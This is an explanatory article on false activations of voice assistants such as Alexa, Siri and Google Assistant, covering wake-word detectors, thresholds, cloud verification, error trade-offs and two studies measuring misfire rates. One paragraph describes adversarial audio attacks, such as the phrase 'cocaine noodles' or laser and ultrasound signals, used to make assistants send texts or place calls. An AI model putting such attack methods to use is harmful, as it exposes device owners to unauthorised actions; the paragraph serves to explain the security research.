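# False activations of voice assistants, and what they show about when an AI should listen or act

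## What is a wake word, and what counts as a false activation?

A voice assistant is a program that carries out spoken requests, such as playing a song, setting a timer or switching off a lamp. The best known are Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri, Google Assistant and Google's newer Gemini for Home. They run on phones, watches and smart speakers, which are internet-connected loudspeakers with microphones. The user starts a request by saying a wake word, which is a fixed word or phrase such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri". Until then the assistant should record nothing. A false activation happens when the assistant starts recording although nobody has said the wake word. It can send part of a private conversation to a company's servers.

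Researchers have measured these errors, and owners have sued over them. The errors also bear on the broader question of how to specify when an AI system may listen or act. A wake word is a very simple way to specify this.

### Why assistants have a wake word

The obvious alternative to a wake word is a push-to-talk button. Speech recognition runs only after someone presses it, which leaves little doubt that the person wants to talk to the machine. But the user needs a free hand and has to be within reach. In describing how it fitted "Hey Siri" to individual users, Apple gives driving and cooking as the situations the feature was for, with the example of setting a timer while putting a turkey in the oven. The feature first appeared on the iPhone 6, where it worked only while the phone was charging. Later models have a low-power processor that can monitor the microphone all day.

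Hands-free use needs a microphone that is always on, but the device usually sends only part of the sound to a server, and the wake word marks which part. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, give two reasons for this design. Sending every conversation in a home to a server would be too invasive, but a cheap speaker has too little computing power and storage to analyse full speech by itself, so it must send something.

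Owners can often choose between wake words. Amazon's speakers can respond to "Alexa", "Amazon", "Computer", "Echo" or "Ziggy", and people also use several of these words in other contexts. A speaker from the Chinese company Tencent responds to the digits 9-4-2-0, which in Chinese sound like "just love you".

### From microphone to answer

A request is easiest to trace on Amazon's Echo smart speaker, because Schönherr and colleagues gained full control of a first-generation model running 2019 software and decrypted the traffic between it and Amazon.

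Even before anyone speaks to it, the device runs a small program, the detector, that checks incoming audio for the wake word. According to Amazon (2023), its devices hold this audio in a short buffer in temporary memory and continuously overwrite it, so no audio reaches the device's permanent storage. Google's speakers do much the same with snippets a few seconds long.

When the detector's score passes a set threshold, the light on top of the Echo turns on almost immediately and shows the direction of the voice. The device also starts encoding audio and notifies Amazon's servers that a stream is coming and where in it the wake word should be. The stream begins a fraction of a second before the wake word on an Echo, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, and as much as a few seconds before it on Google's devices, according to Google. Amazon's servers then check for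 the wake word again with a larger model, which is called cloud verification. If they find it, they transcribe the request and prepare a reply while the light changes to a circling pattern. The reply arrives as an audio file, and as the speaker plays it, the server signals the device to stop sending sound from the microphone. The light goes off when playback ends. By default, a recording and a transcript stay in the owner's account, where they can be reviewed and deleted.

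According to Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025), iPhones with an A12 chip or later process the audio of requests entirely on the phone in some languages, unless the user chooses to share it. Washington University in St. Louis reported that Amazon Echo owners have lost the option of local processing, and that all their spoken commands now go to Amazon's cloud. Some Echo models can still switch a light on during an internet outage, but they upload the recording once the connection returns.

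### Listening, transmitting, storing and acting

The everyday question "is it listening?" covers several activities that can come apart. Amazon assures customers that they will always know when Alexa is listening to their request, because a blue light glows. "Listening" in that sentence means the period after a detection. In the plainer sense, the device was listening before the light came on and will go on doing so afterwards. It helps to keep four words distinct:

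- Listening is the processing of sound on the device, which goes on all the time.
- Transmitting is the sending of audio from the device to a company's servers.
- Storing is the keeping of a recording or transcript after the request is over.
- Acting is whatever the assistant does in response, from speaking an answer to placing an order.

Any of these can occur without the next. If a sound resembles the wake word but scores too low, an Echo transmits nothing. If the sound passes the detector but fails cloud verification, Amazon's servers end the stream, but the Echo has already sent them a second or two of audio. The assistant doesn't answer or act, and someone in another room might never know that the device sent a recording.

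A company can delete a recording and still keep a transcript of it. Apple does not store the audio of Siri requests unless the user opts in, but its *Siri, Dictation & Privacy* states that it stores transcripts under a random identifier and may keep them for up to two years. Google does not save recordings by default either, although a user's account may hold a record of the interaction. If an Amazon customer chooses not to save recordings, Amazon still keeps transcripts on its servers for 30 days. The consequences of an assistant acting depend on what the owner has connected to it. Alexa allows purchases by voice unless the owner turns them off or requires a spoken code.

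Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played television programmes to smart speakers and watched for three separate signals. The speaker's light showed that it was interpreting audio as a possible command, a burst of network traffic showed that it was transmitting, and an entry in the owner's online activity log showed that the company had stored something. The signals usually appeared together. But in four instances a speaker lit up and no entry appeared in the log, and in three of those the team saw signs that the speaker had sent audio. They could not tell whether the logs were incomplete or the companies had received the audio without keeping it.

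### The promise to owners

Amazon says on its privacy page that its speakers don't keep or upload any sound "unless the device detects the wake word" or someone presses a button. Google similarly says that its assistant sends nothing until it detects an activation.

Both sentences are about detecting the wake word, and neither makes the transfer of audio depend on somebody having said it. A false activation is also a detection, so a speaker that uploads part of a family quarrel because one word resembled "Alexa" has behaved as described. People who live with the devices probably expect a stronger guarantee. Dubois and colleagues assume that anyone within range of the microphone expects only commands that follow a wake word to leave the house. The companies acknowledge false activations elsewhere. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* have an entry on them, and Google mentions that a noise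 resembling "Hey Google" can end standby. A bystander, meaning a person in range who did not buy the device, set it up or agree to its terms, has little reason to have read any of this.

### Two errors and their names

In a false activation, a device responds although nobody said the wake word, and in a missed activation, somebody says the word and the device does not respond. Apple's engineers call these a false accept and a false reject. They give "are you serious" and "in Syria today" as phrases that can cause a false accept on a phone set to respond to "Hey Siri". They measure false rejects as a share of the times the user said the phrase. False accepts have no such total, since a device could in principle go off at any moment, so engineers usually count them per hour of sound.

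Users are also more likely to notice a missed wake word than a false activation. When the speaker stays silent, they know at once and repeat the word, but the only sign of a false activation may be a brief flicker of light. Manufacturers tend to design the devices to respond too often rather than too rarely. In Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *When speech assistants listen even though they shouldn't*, Dorothea Kolossa, one of Schönherr's co-authors, says the devices are deliberately somewhat forgiving because they have to understand their users.

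Courts and researchers have no settled vocabulary for false activations, and their terms do not all cover the same events. In Garner v. Amazon, the court's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) uses Amazon's term, "false wakes". The people suing Google adopted the engineers' term and capitalized it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Google Assistant Privacy Class Action* website.

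| Term | Who uses it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Misactivation | Dubois and colleagues | Any activation without the wake word |
| Accidental trigger | Schönherr and colleagues | An unrelated word or sound that the device treats as its wake word |
| False wake | Amazon | A similar sound, such as "Alex", and also "Alexa" spoken on radio or television |
| Unintended activation | Google | A sound like "Hey Google", and also an accidental press of a button |
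| Unintended activation | Apple | A similar phrase from anyone, and also "Hey Siri" from someone other than the phone's main user |
| False Accept | Plaintiffs in the Google case | Activation when the user did not intentionally say the hot word or activate the assistant by hand |

These differences affect any comparison of figures. If a character in a television drama says "Alexa" and a nearby speaker activates, that is a false wake under Amazon's definition. Dubois and colleagues would have excluded it, because they ignored every activation for which the captions contained the exact wake word within 20 seconds before or after. "Alexandria" did not count as "Alexa", and "Siri" alone did not count as "Hey Siri".

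### Four situations that look alike

From the sofa, all that an owner sees is a light that nobody wanted. At least four different things may lie behind it.

In the strict sense, a false activation happens when nobody said the wake word but the detector scored some other sound as if somebody had. Schönherr and colleagues found that both the device and Amazon's cloud mistook "a letter", in an episode of *Game of Thrones*, for "Alexa". This kind of false activation is the main subject here. It is a factual error that a better detector would not have made.

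A different kind of error occurs when somebody does say the wake word, but not to the device. The word may come from an advertisement, or from two people discussing the product. The detector has recognised the sound correctly, but the device cannot measure whether a person wants its help and uses the sound as a proxy. Google comes close to acknowledging this when it explains that its assistant may activate because it "incorrectly detected that you wanted its help". Better recognition of the word "Alexa" will not remove this kind of error, which is why it matters so much to the argument about specification.

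Whether a device should respond to its wake word can also depend on the context and the speaker. When characters in the programmes that Dubois and colleagues played said "computer", the speakers set to that wake word usually stayed silent. The team took this as a sign that manufacturers try to avoid activations when the word is out of context. Taken literally, each silence was a missed activation, but it was also what anyone in the room would have wanted. Devices also differ in who is meant to use them. If a visitor's "Hey Siri" activates someone else's iPhone, Apple calls it an imposter accept, whereas makers of smart speakers intend visitors to be able to use them.

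Newer features let users skip the wake word for part of a conversation, so the assistant has to detect whether speech is device-directed, meaning intended for the assistant. Amazon's Follow Up Mode lets a user continue after an answer without repeating "Alexa", and it is on by default when a customer joins Alexa+, the current version of the assistant. Amazon says the mode may misfire if the user starts talking to someone else in the room. Google's *Make chats more natural and efficient with Continued Conversation* describes an optional equivalent that keeps the microphone active for a few seconds after each answer. Once enabled, it applies to everyone in the house, including guests. Errors in these modes are responses to speech not meant for the device, rather than false activations in the strict sense, because the device was not waiting for a wake word.

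An outsider may also set the device off on purpose. A 2015 study by Vaidya and co-authors, described by Schönherr and colleagues, found that Google's phone assistant mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google" and explained how an attacker could use this to send texts, place calls or open a website. Other researchers have issued commands with lasers and ultrasound. Attacks may exploit the same acoustic weakness that causes accidental activations, and Dubois and colleagues warn that the maker of a commercial or a YouTube video could take advantage of it. But an attacker searches for sounds that work, so the frequency of accidents in ordinary talk is a poor measure of the danger from attacks.

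Tests from 2019 and 2020 do not support the suspicion that companies record continuously by design and use the wake word as a pretence. Dubois and colleagues found no evidence of constant recording and no clear evidence of secret wake words. Schönherr and colleagues, who could read the Echo's decrypted traffic, confirmed that it sent microphone audio only while its light was on. Network traffic patterns suggested the same for the other brands they tested, except that a speaker from the Chinese company Xiaomi seemed to upload sounds that had narrowly failed its own detector, without turning on the light. Dubois and colleagues used only television dialogue and left non-verbal sounds for later work, so their search for secret wake words would have missed a device that responded to, say, breaking glass. Amazon now openly offers that function as a setting the owner can turn on.

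## How does a device decide that it has heard its wake word?

The detector scores how closely the last second or so of sound resembles the wake word, and the device activates if the score exceeds a threshold. At this stage, the device does not determine what people are saying or whom they are addressing.

### From sound to a score

Garai and Samui (2025) point out in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* that running the detector on the device protects privacy and saves the power that constant uploading would use. But the detector has to be small, because the devices they consider typically have less than 2 megabytes of flash memory.

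Apple published a description of its "Hey Siri" detector in 2017. *A Cascade Architecture for Keyword Spotting on Mobile Devices* (Gruenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2017) describes Google's detector, which has the same main parts. The basic design has lasted. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (Saladukha, Koriabkin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar detector for the smart speakers of Yandex, a Russian technology company.

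A microphone signal is a series of measurements, 16,000 a second on an iPhone. The software first cuts this signal into short slices called frames. Yandex's detector uses 25-millisecond frames and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring frames overlap and no sound is lost at a boundary.

The software then reduces each frame to a few dozen numbers, called acoustic features. Yandex's detector uses 40, each measuring the sound's energy in one frequency band. The bands follow a scale based on human hearing. These features drop much of a voice's fine detail but keep the broad patterns that distinguish one vowel or consonant from another.

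A small neural network takes the features and estimates which speech sound is present. Apple's network takes about 20 frames (0.2 seconds of sound) at a time and gives a probability for each of about 20 classes. Most are the beginnings, middles and ends of the sounds in "Hey Siri", one is silence, and another covers all other speech. Apple's full speech recogniser distinguishes thousands of classes. The smallest network Apple describes has five layers of 32 units each. Yandex's network has about 750,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and takes up 3.4 megabytes.

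The network's training determines what it accepts. Before the hands-free feature existed, some people said "Hey Siri" after pressing the button. Apple began with recordings of them and added general speech for contrast. It allowed for two American pronunciations of "Siri", one with the first vowel of "serious" and one with the first vowel of "Syria". This probably helps explain why "are you serious" and "in Syria today" can set off an iPhone.

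A fifth of a second is too short to contain the whole phrase, so the detector has to combine the network's outputs over time. Apple keeps a running score for each position in the phrase and updates it at every frame:

F(i, t) = max[ s(i) + F(i, t−1), m(i−1) + F(i−1, t−1) ] + q(i, t)

Here F(i, t) is the running score for having reached position i of the phrase at frame t, and q(i, t) is the logarithm of the network's score for the sound at that position. At each frame, the speaker may still be on the same sound or may have just moved on from the one before it, and the formula keeps whichever possibility scores higher. The terms s and m are penalties for staying and moving on, which Apple derived from how long people usually hold each sound. The running score for the last position peaks just after someone finishes saying "Hey Siri", and the device compares this score with the threshold.

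Google's formula averages the network's output for each sound over recent frames to smooth out flickers. It then takes the highest values that the wake word's sounds reach in the right order, multiplies them and takes a root, giving a score between 0 and 1. For example, if a wake word had three sounds and a stretch of conversation matched them with values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product would be 0.216 and the score would be its cube root, 0.6. A phrase can therefore score fairly high even when part of it is plainly different from the wake word, because good matches on the other sounds make up for the poor one.

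Apple's small detector is also limited because it puts all speech other than "Hey Siri" into a single class. A full speech recogniser can compare "Hey Siri" with a specific similar phrase, such as "Hey, seriously", and choose the better fit. The small detector has no entry for "Hey, seriously", so it can only measure how well the sound fits "Hey Siri".

Some recent detectors don't identify separate speech sounds. In *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) used an existing speech-recognition model without further training. They averaged its internal output over a 1.5-second window, which moved forward a tenth of a second at a time, and measured how similar the result was to the average for 40 recordings of the wake word, "Hey Snips". The part of the model they used has about 20 million parameters, making it more than 25 times the size of Yandex's detector, but their method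 also compares a score with a threshold.

### The thresholds inside an Amazon Echo

Manufacturers rarely disclose the thresholds of products on sale. Schönherr and colleagues found them in a first-generation Echo that they took apart. Its detection program, Pryon, began as an offshoot of Kaldi, a free speech-recognition toolkit. The Echo had four wake words at the time, and the device held a separate model for each, in several languages. The model for "Computer" was smaller than 2 megabytes, yet detection used about half of the Echo's processor time.

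Pryon's scores run from 0 to 1. In normal use, the Echo accepted a sound as the wake word if it scored above 0.57. The software labelled a score between 0.1 and 0.57 a "near miss", and the Echo did not activate. When the device was playing music or in a call, the threshold fell to 0.43.

The share of sounds scoring 0.57 that are real wake words depends partly on how often people say the word near the device, which no one can determine from a one-second recording, so the share need not be 57%. Apple's engineers had the same problem in training. Their network's raw probabilities partly reflected how common each sound was in the training recordings, which had little to do with conditions in use, so the engineers corrected for this.

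Amazon presumably uses the lower threshold because the Echo's own loudspeaker drowns out the user. In a sound-isolated room, Saladukha and colleagues found that their detector, using one ordinary microphone channel, missed 26.7% of wake words when the noise was 10 decibels louder than the speaker's voice, and 71.2% at 15 decibels louder. A lower threshold recovers some of these, but during a song the Echo also accepts every other sound that scores between 0.43 and 0.57, including ones it would have ignored in a quiet room.

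A lower threshold causes more false activations, so Apple lowers its threshold only briefly. If a sound scores just under the normal threshold, the phone becomes more sensitive for a few seconds, on the assumption that a user whose "Hey Siri" failed will repeat it. Apple reports that this made the feature much easier to use without adding many false activations.

When a sound scores near the threshold, small differences can change the outcome. Schönherr and colleagues sometimes got different results when they played the same audio to their speakers twice. They attribute this partly to slight background noise and to the frames starting at slightly different points in the sound each time. These differences do not matter for a sound that scores 0.2 or 0.9, but they can push a sound at 0.56 over the threshold. The team thinks most accidental triggers are probably borderline cases like this.

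### Later checks on the device and in the cloud

Most products rely on more than one score. Google's phone system used a chain of detectors, each larger than the one before. The first ran all day on a low-power chip that typically had 128 kilobytes of memory. A buffer holding the last two seconds of sound took up half of that memory, and the detection model had to fit into 13 kilobytes. When the model's score passed its threshold, the chip woke the phone's main processor, which checked the buffered sound with a larger model.

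The first detector can be lenient because the second will reject most of its mistakes, but it cannot be too lenient, since each check by the second briefly draws ten to a hundred times as much current. Because a genuine wake word must pass both detectors, it is also more likely to be missed. Google's engineers trained both models on the same data and gave them similar rates of missed activations, so that they would mostly miss the same utterances. On phones, they then compared the voice with the owner's, which made false activations five to ten times rarer and raised the rate of missed activations by less than one percentage point. Makers of smart speakers cannot use this filter if they want visitors to be able to use the device.

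Cloud verification adds a still larger model, on the company's servers. Amazon's *Wake Word Verification Requirements* apply to other manufacturers that build Alexa into their products. Their devices must start the audio stream half a second before the wake word, to give the server a sample of the background noise, and must send two numbers marking where the device estimates the word starts and ends. If the server does not find the word, it discards the recording.

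According to Amazon's *Enable Wake Word Verification*, the server then ends the stream with an instruction called StopCapture. Amazon says this check can catch words such as "Alex", "election" and "Alexis". The check also looks for "Alexa" in advertisements, where the device's own detector has identified the word correctly.

In *Keyword Spotting for Google Assistant Using Contextual Speech Recognition*, Michaely, Zhang and colleagues at Google had the server transcribe both the supposed wake word and the request after it, then search the transcript for "Ok Google" or "Hey Google". If neither phrase appeared, the server suppressed the request. This stopped 89% of the false activations in their test set.

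The text search has a similar threshold problem. A speech recogniser combines what the audio sounds like with what people are likely to say. Google had trained its recogniser mostly on requests without the wake word, so it treated "Ok Google" as an unlikely way to begin a sentence and was liable to transcribe it as something else. The engineers raised the probability of the phrase at the start of a request and chose the amount by testing its effect on both kinds of error. If the increase is too small, the server rejects genuine requests, but too large an increase makes it detect the wake word in sounds that only resemble it.

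Apple describes this second danger in a later account, written when iPhones began to respond to "Siri" as well as "Hey Siri". Its engineers found that speech recognisers sometimes "hallucinate" the wake word, which they attribute partly to its frequency in the training data. The later checks in Apple's system therefore do not depend on the best transcript alone. One measures how many rival transcripts fit the sound, since a clear request usually has few and background noise has many. Another uses only the sound, including its intonation. A third uses the text to determine whether the speaker is addressing an assistant or merely talking about Siri. On recent devices, all of these checks run locally, so the larger models no longer require an upload.

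### The trade-off curve

However many checks a device runs, the scores of wake words and other sounds overlap. An owner's mumbled "Alexa" from the next room may score lower than an actor's clear "a letter" beside the speaker. No threshold can then accept only the owner's, because a low one accepts both, a high one rejects both, and one between the two scores accepts only the actor's. A better model reduces the overlap, but moving the threshold only trades false activations for missed wake words, or the reverse.

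Gruenstein and colleagues measured this trade-off using 924 hours of television audio and 65,581 recordings of people saying the wake word. They varied the strictness of the first detector and left the second unchanged.

| False activations per hour, first detector | False activations per hour, both detectors | Wake words missed, first detector | Wake words missed, both detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
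| 0.5 | 0.006 | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.006 | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 1.2% | 3.5% |

Reducing the first detector's misses from 4.1% to 1.2% increased its false activations 20-fold. The second detector removed nearly all of them, but the combined results still showed a trade-off between misses and false activations. The lowest false activation rates are also uncertain. A rate of 0.006 an hour means only five or six false activations in 924 hours of television, so a few more or fewer would change the rate considerably. Apple tests on thousands of hours of recordings because it wants to measure rates as low as one false activation a week, or about 0.006 an hour.

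Engineers plot the trade-off as a curve, with false activations on one axis and missed activations on the other. They score a large set of recordings once, then count both errors at many thresholds. *LLM-Synth4KWS* (2025), for example, moves the threshold from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Each threshold gives one point, and the points form a detection error trade-off curve. Changing the threshold moves a detector along its curve. A better detector has a curve closer to the corner where both errors are zero, and in Apple's plot the larger of two networks has the lower curve. The point on the curve where a product runs is called its operating point.

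Some researchers summarise the curve by its equal error rate, the value at which the two error rates are the same. This works for *LLM-Synth4KWS* because it tests on separate short clips, so both rates are percentages of clips. Apple rejects the measure for a device that listens all day, because false activations are counted per hour and missed wake words as a percentage, so the two cannot be equated.

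To compare detectors fairly, engineers fix the rate of one kind of error and measure the other. Saladukha and colleagues set every version of their detector to 0.1 false activations an hour and compared the misses on a test set of about 50,000 recordings from users' speakers. The basic version missed 7.5% of wake words, and doubling the size of the network reduced this only to 7.0%. The best version, which missed 5.5%, combined the ordinary microphone signal with one from which software had removed noise, using a small additional network to set the weight of each. With the cleaned signal alone, the detector missed 8.8%, more than with the ordinary signal, probably because the software treats sounds from more than a second before the wake word as noise, and sometimes those sounds are the user's own voice.

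Kim and colleagues' two models are harder to rank because each is better on one type of error. The full model produced 0.47 false activations an hour and missed 4.51% of wake words, while a compressed version produced 0.26 and missed 6.72%. These results don't show whether compression made the detector worse overall or only traded more misses for fewer false activations. Marketing figures can leave out even more. PPC Land's *Amazon announces four new Echo devices with custom silicon for Alexa* reports that a new chip improves wake-word detection "by over 50%", which could mean fewer missed activations, fewer false ones or some of each.

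The same choice arises with much larger models. Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav (2026), in *Not All Speech Is Intent*, used recordings from a commercial voice assistant to test a check that runs after transcription. In their baseline version, a language model with 14 billion parameters estimated the probability that each activation was unintended, and the system suppressed activations that scored above a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, it stopped 55% of unintended activations, but also suppressed 6% of genuine requests with clear sound and 21% of those with noise or other problems. At 0.95, it suppressed none of the clear requests but stopped only 3% of unintended activations.

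### Illustrative calculation: one error in 360,000 decisions

A rate of 0.1 false activations an hour, the level at which Yandex compares its detectors, may not sound very strict. But a detector makes a great many decisions. If it produces a score every tenth of a second, as Kim and colleagues' does, it makes

10 × 60 × 60 = 36,000 decisions an hour.

One false activation in ten hours is then one error in 360,000 decisions.

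An error rate that looks good on separate clips can be useless for continuous listening. In their tests on single words, Kim and colleagues allowed the detector to accept up to 1% of the wrong words. If a device made 36,000 decisions an hour and 1% of them were separate false activations, it would go off 360 times an hour. This calculation is simplified, because successive windows of audio overlap almost completely and their scores rise and fall together. Kim and colleagues count neighbouring windows above the threshold as one activation.

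Overall accuracy is misleading for the same reason. Elvers, Landau and Parker Jones (2025), in *Elementary, My Dear Watson*, tried to detect a chosen word in recordings of a person's brain activity as they listened to an audiobook. The chosen word made up only 24 of the 4,660 words in their test, so a detector that never responded would have been right 99.5% of the time while missing every instance of it.

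### Illustrative calculation: how many activations are false

An owner sees only the activations, so for the owner the important question is what share of them are false. This depends on how often people use the device. Elvers and colleagues give a formula that connects the quantities, and rearranged it reads

share of activations that are genuine = R × λ / (R × λ + FA),

where R is the share of wake words that the device detects, λ is the number of times an hour that someone says the wake word to it, and FA is the number of false activations an hour.

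Suppose a speaker falsely activates 0.1 times an hour, people are around it for 16 hours a day, and it detects 95% of genuine requests. It will have 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 false activations a day, however much its owner uses it. If the owner makes ten requests a day, the speaker responds correctly to 9.5 of them on average, so 1.6 of its 11.1 activations are false, or 14%. If the owner makes only one request a day, it gives 0.95 correct responses on average, so 1.6 of its 2.55 activations are false, or 63%.

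The detector is the same in both homes and makes mistakes equally often. Most of its activations in the second home are false because it can activate by mistake during 16 hours of the day but receives only one request. With these figures, false activations outnumber genuine ones for anyone who makes fewer than about 1.7 requests a day.

The table repeats the calculation for two other rates. Elvers and colleagues give 0.5 an hour as an example of the level at which modern small detectors operate, and 0.006 an hour is the lowest rate in Google's measurements.

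| False activations per hour | False activations per 16-hour day | Share false with ten requests a day | Share false with one request a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 46% | 89% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 14% | 63% |
| 0.006 | 0.1 | 1% | 9% |

These figures are not estimates for any real home. Google measured its rates on uninterrupted television sound, and Kim and colleagues joined their test recordings together without pauses, whereas most homes are quiet for part of the day. Cloud verification would also stop some of the false activations before the assistant answered. In real homes too, the share of activations that are false rises as requests become rarer, and a manufacturer can't change how often people talk to its product.

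An assistant without a wake word faces a milder version of the same problem, since it has to pick out the speech meant for it from everything else people say. In the deployments that *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes, about 8% of the stretches of speech the device picked up were addressed to it. Suppose such a system correctly judged 95% of the speech meant for it and 95% of the rest. Out of 100 stretches of speech, it would respond to 7.6 of the 8 meant for it and 4.6 of the other 92, so 38% of its responses would be to people who were not talking to it.

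## How often do smart speakers activate by mistake?

In 2019 and 2020, two university groups played recorded speech to smart speakers for hundreds of hours and counted the false activations. Their figures describe the devices of that time. While speech was playing, the worst speaker activated by mistake as often as once every hour and a half or so, and the best about once every 35 hours. Most homes are quiet for much of the day, and the recordings that owners found in their accounts suggest about three unintended ones a week.

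### 134 hours of television

Dubois and colleagues used 217 Netflix episodes from 12 series, including *The Office*, *Grey's Anatomy* and *Narcos*, as their source of speech. The episodes total 134 hours and contain 1.06 million words. The team could replay them identically and take the text of every line from the subtitles. Having people read scripts would have been slow and would have supplied only a few voices. Audiobooks usually have a single narrator, and written prose differs from conversation.

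The team tested seven speakers: a Google Home Mini, an Apple HomePod, a Harman Kardon Invoke with Microsoft's assistant Cortana, and four Amazon Echo Dots, two from the second generation and two from the third. An Echo Dot responds to one wake word at a time, so the team ran extra rounds to test both generations with "Alexa", "Amazon", "Echo" and "Computer", for a total of 11 combinations of device and wake word. The speakers stood in an insulated cabinet beside ordinary loudspeakers, which played at about the volume of a casual conversation. A small trial outside the cabinet gave similar results.

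The researchers played all 134 hours twice in Boston, in November 2019, and twice in London, in January 2020. The London tests did not include the Invoke, because Harman Kardon did not sell it in Britain. The team monitored the speakers' lights, network traffic and online logs, but based its counts on the lights because the HomePod and the Invoke offered no log and their traffic was hard to interpret. A camera filmed the lights, and the team checked every apparent activation by eye. The camera may have missed some activations, so the team treats its counts as a minimum.

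In the Boston tests, the Invoke had the most false activations, with 54. The second-generation Echo Dot set to "Echo" had 53, and the HomePod had 51. If the same line of dialogue set off a speaker both times it was played, the team counted it once. On the project's website, Dubois and colleagues report 0.40 activations an hour for the Invoke and the Echo Dot and 0.38 for the HomePod, dividing the counts by the 134 hours it took to play the material once. Those rates are right only if every line that set off a speaker did so both times. If each did so only once, the Invoke activated 54 times in 268 hours, or 0.20 an hour. The true rate is between 0.20 and 0.40, and probably closer to 0.20, because most of the lines set off a speaker in fewer than a quarter of the repeated tests.

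The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, 0.95 an hour. This is the rate for the second-generation Echo Dot, set to "Echo", during *Riverdale*. It is the highest of 132 rates, one for each pairing of 11 device and wake-word combinations with 12 series, and it rests on only about ten false activations. (The website lists the same figure for the Google Home Mini during *The West Wing*, but according to the paper's detailed results, that speaker's worst series was *The Big Bang Theory*, at 0.60 an hour.) A third-generation Echo Dot set to "Alexa" did not exceed 0.18 an hour on any series, which is about two false activations in 11 hours.

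Another widely reported figure, 19 false activations a day, is out of date. In February 2020, Dubois and colleagues posted preliminary results from 125 hours of the same series, with averages of 1.5 to 19 activations a day depending on the device. The *Independent* put the 19 in a headline about how often speakers might record their users. A "day" in these results meant 24 hours of uninterrupted television. The team replaced the results that July, saying it had improved its analysis. At the final rates of 0.20 to 0.40 an hour, the worst device would activate by mistake about 5 to 10 times in 24 hours of television.

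The same soundtracks caused fewer false activations in London than in Boston on every device except the Echo Dots set to "Amazon". The two cities also shared only five triggers for the Google Home Mini and none for most of the Amazon combinations. British smart speakers may use a different detection model, but the rooms and cabinets differed too. Most triggers worked only some of the time, so even two identical set-ups would have produced different lists of triggers. A measured rate therefore depends on the room and the audio as well as the device.

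### Thirteen days of recorded speech

Schönherr and colleagues used a wider range of audio and checked each false activation more strictly. They placed 11 speakers from eight manufacturers about a metre from a loudspeaker in a soundproof chamber. Seven worked in English: a Google Home Mini, a HomePod, an Invoke and four third-generation Echo Dots, each set to a different wake word. Three worked in Chinese and one in German. The researchers taped a light sensor over each speaker's indicator light. From time to time they played every wake word as a test, and if any speaker failed to respond properly, the system restarted them all.

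The English audio consisted of 13 samples of 24 hours each, or 312 hours. Five came from television series, such as *Game of Thrones* and *The Simpsons*, and four from American evening news programmes. The other four came from collections that engineers use to develop speech recognition: audiobooks read by volunteers, short clips contributed by the public, readings from the *Wall Street Journal*, and dinner parties recorded in people's homes (the CHiME collection).

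The team played each sample twice and logged each time a speaker's light came on. They then replayed a ten-second clip of each possible false activation ten times and dropped any that never triggered the speaker again. Finally, two people independently reviewed a video of each remaining case and threw out any in which somebody had said the wake word or a related word, such as "Alexander" or "computerized".

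Like Dubois and colleagues, the team produced a list of triggers from two playbacks. The table therefore gives two hourly rates, one assuming that every trigger worked in both playbacks and one assuming that each worked in only one.

| Wake word | Speaker | Triggers in 312 hours of audio | Per hour, if each worked in both plays | Per hour, if each worked in one play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cortana" | Invoke | 198 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
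| "Alexa" | Echo Dot | 100 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| "Computer" | Echo Dot | 80 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| "Amazon" | Echo Dot | 67 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| "Echo" | Echo Dot | 43 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| "OK Google" or "Hey Google" | Home Mini | 23 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| "Hey Siri" | HomePod | 9 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The paper's text gives slightly lower totals, such as 99 for "Alexa" and 16 for Google. For every wake word, the difference equals the number of triggers in the dinner-party recordings, which the text omits. Omitting them hardly changes the total for "Alexa", but it removes 7 of Google's 23 triggers and 10 of the 67 for "Amazon". The dinner-party recordings are also the closest to household talk in either study, so the full totals are better to use.

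These figures all count how often a speaker's light came on, but a speaker that lights up does not always answer. Judging mainly by how long each light stayed on, the team estimated that about half of the triggers also passed the check on the company's servers, with some variation between wake words. Only 8 of the Invoke's triggers did. The detector on the Invoke itself was the most error-prone in the test, but Microsoft's servers caught nearly all of its mistakes.

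Speech caused almost all of the false activations. The team also played about six hours of environmental noise without speech or music, and none of the speakers responded. Had the noise triggered the seven English-language devices as often as speech did, they would have activated about ten times in total.

The language of the speech mattered too. The Invoke, which expected American English, activated by mistake 38 times during 12 hours of a Chinese newscast. That rate of 3.2 an hour was five times its rate on English audio. Similarly, Dubois and colleagues found that much of the *Narcos* dialogue that set off speakers was in Spanish. A bilingual family might therefore have far more false activations than either study's averages suggest. The reader's sex made no noticeable difference. The speaker set to "Alexa" had 31 triggers in 48 hours of women reading aloud and 33 in 48 hours of men.

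### Why the HomePod did badly in one study and well in the other

By the same calculation, the HomePod's rate was 0.38 an hour in the study by Dubois and colleagues and 0.03 in the one by Schönherr and colleagues, a 13-fold difference. The Invoke had the worst rate in both studies, so a general difference in strictness cannot fully explain the gap.

Part of the difference comes from verification. Dubois and colleagues counted a false activation even if it never happened again, whereas Schönherr and colleagues required it to recur at least once in ten replays. That rule removes some unreliable triggers, but a sound that sets off a speaker one time in ten still has a 65% chance of passing. Dubois and colleagues also replayed their clips, and nine of the HomePod's 51 triggers worked in more than three-quarters of the tests. If only those nine counted, the HomePod in Boston would have had 0.07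 false activations an hour over 134 hours of audio, still more than twice the rate Schönherr and colleagues found with a much looser rule.

The two teams also had different rules for excluding words. Dubois and colleagues excluded only exact wake words, so "Siri" without "Hey" could have added to the HomePod's count. Schönherr and colleagues would probably have discarded it as a related word. This probably doesn't matter much, because the repeatable HomePod triggers that Dubois and colleagues list are mostly ordinary phrases such as "Hey, Charity".

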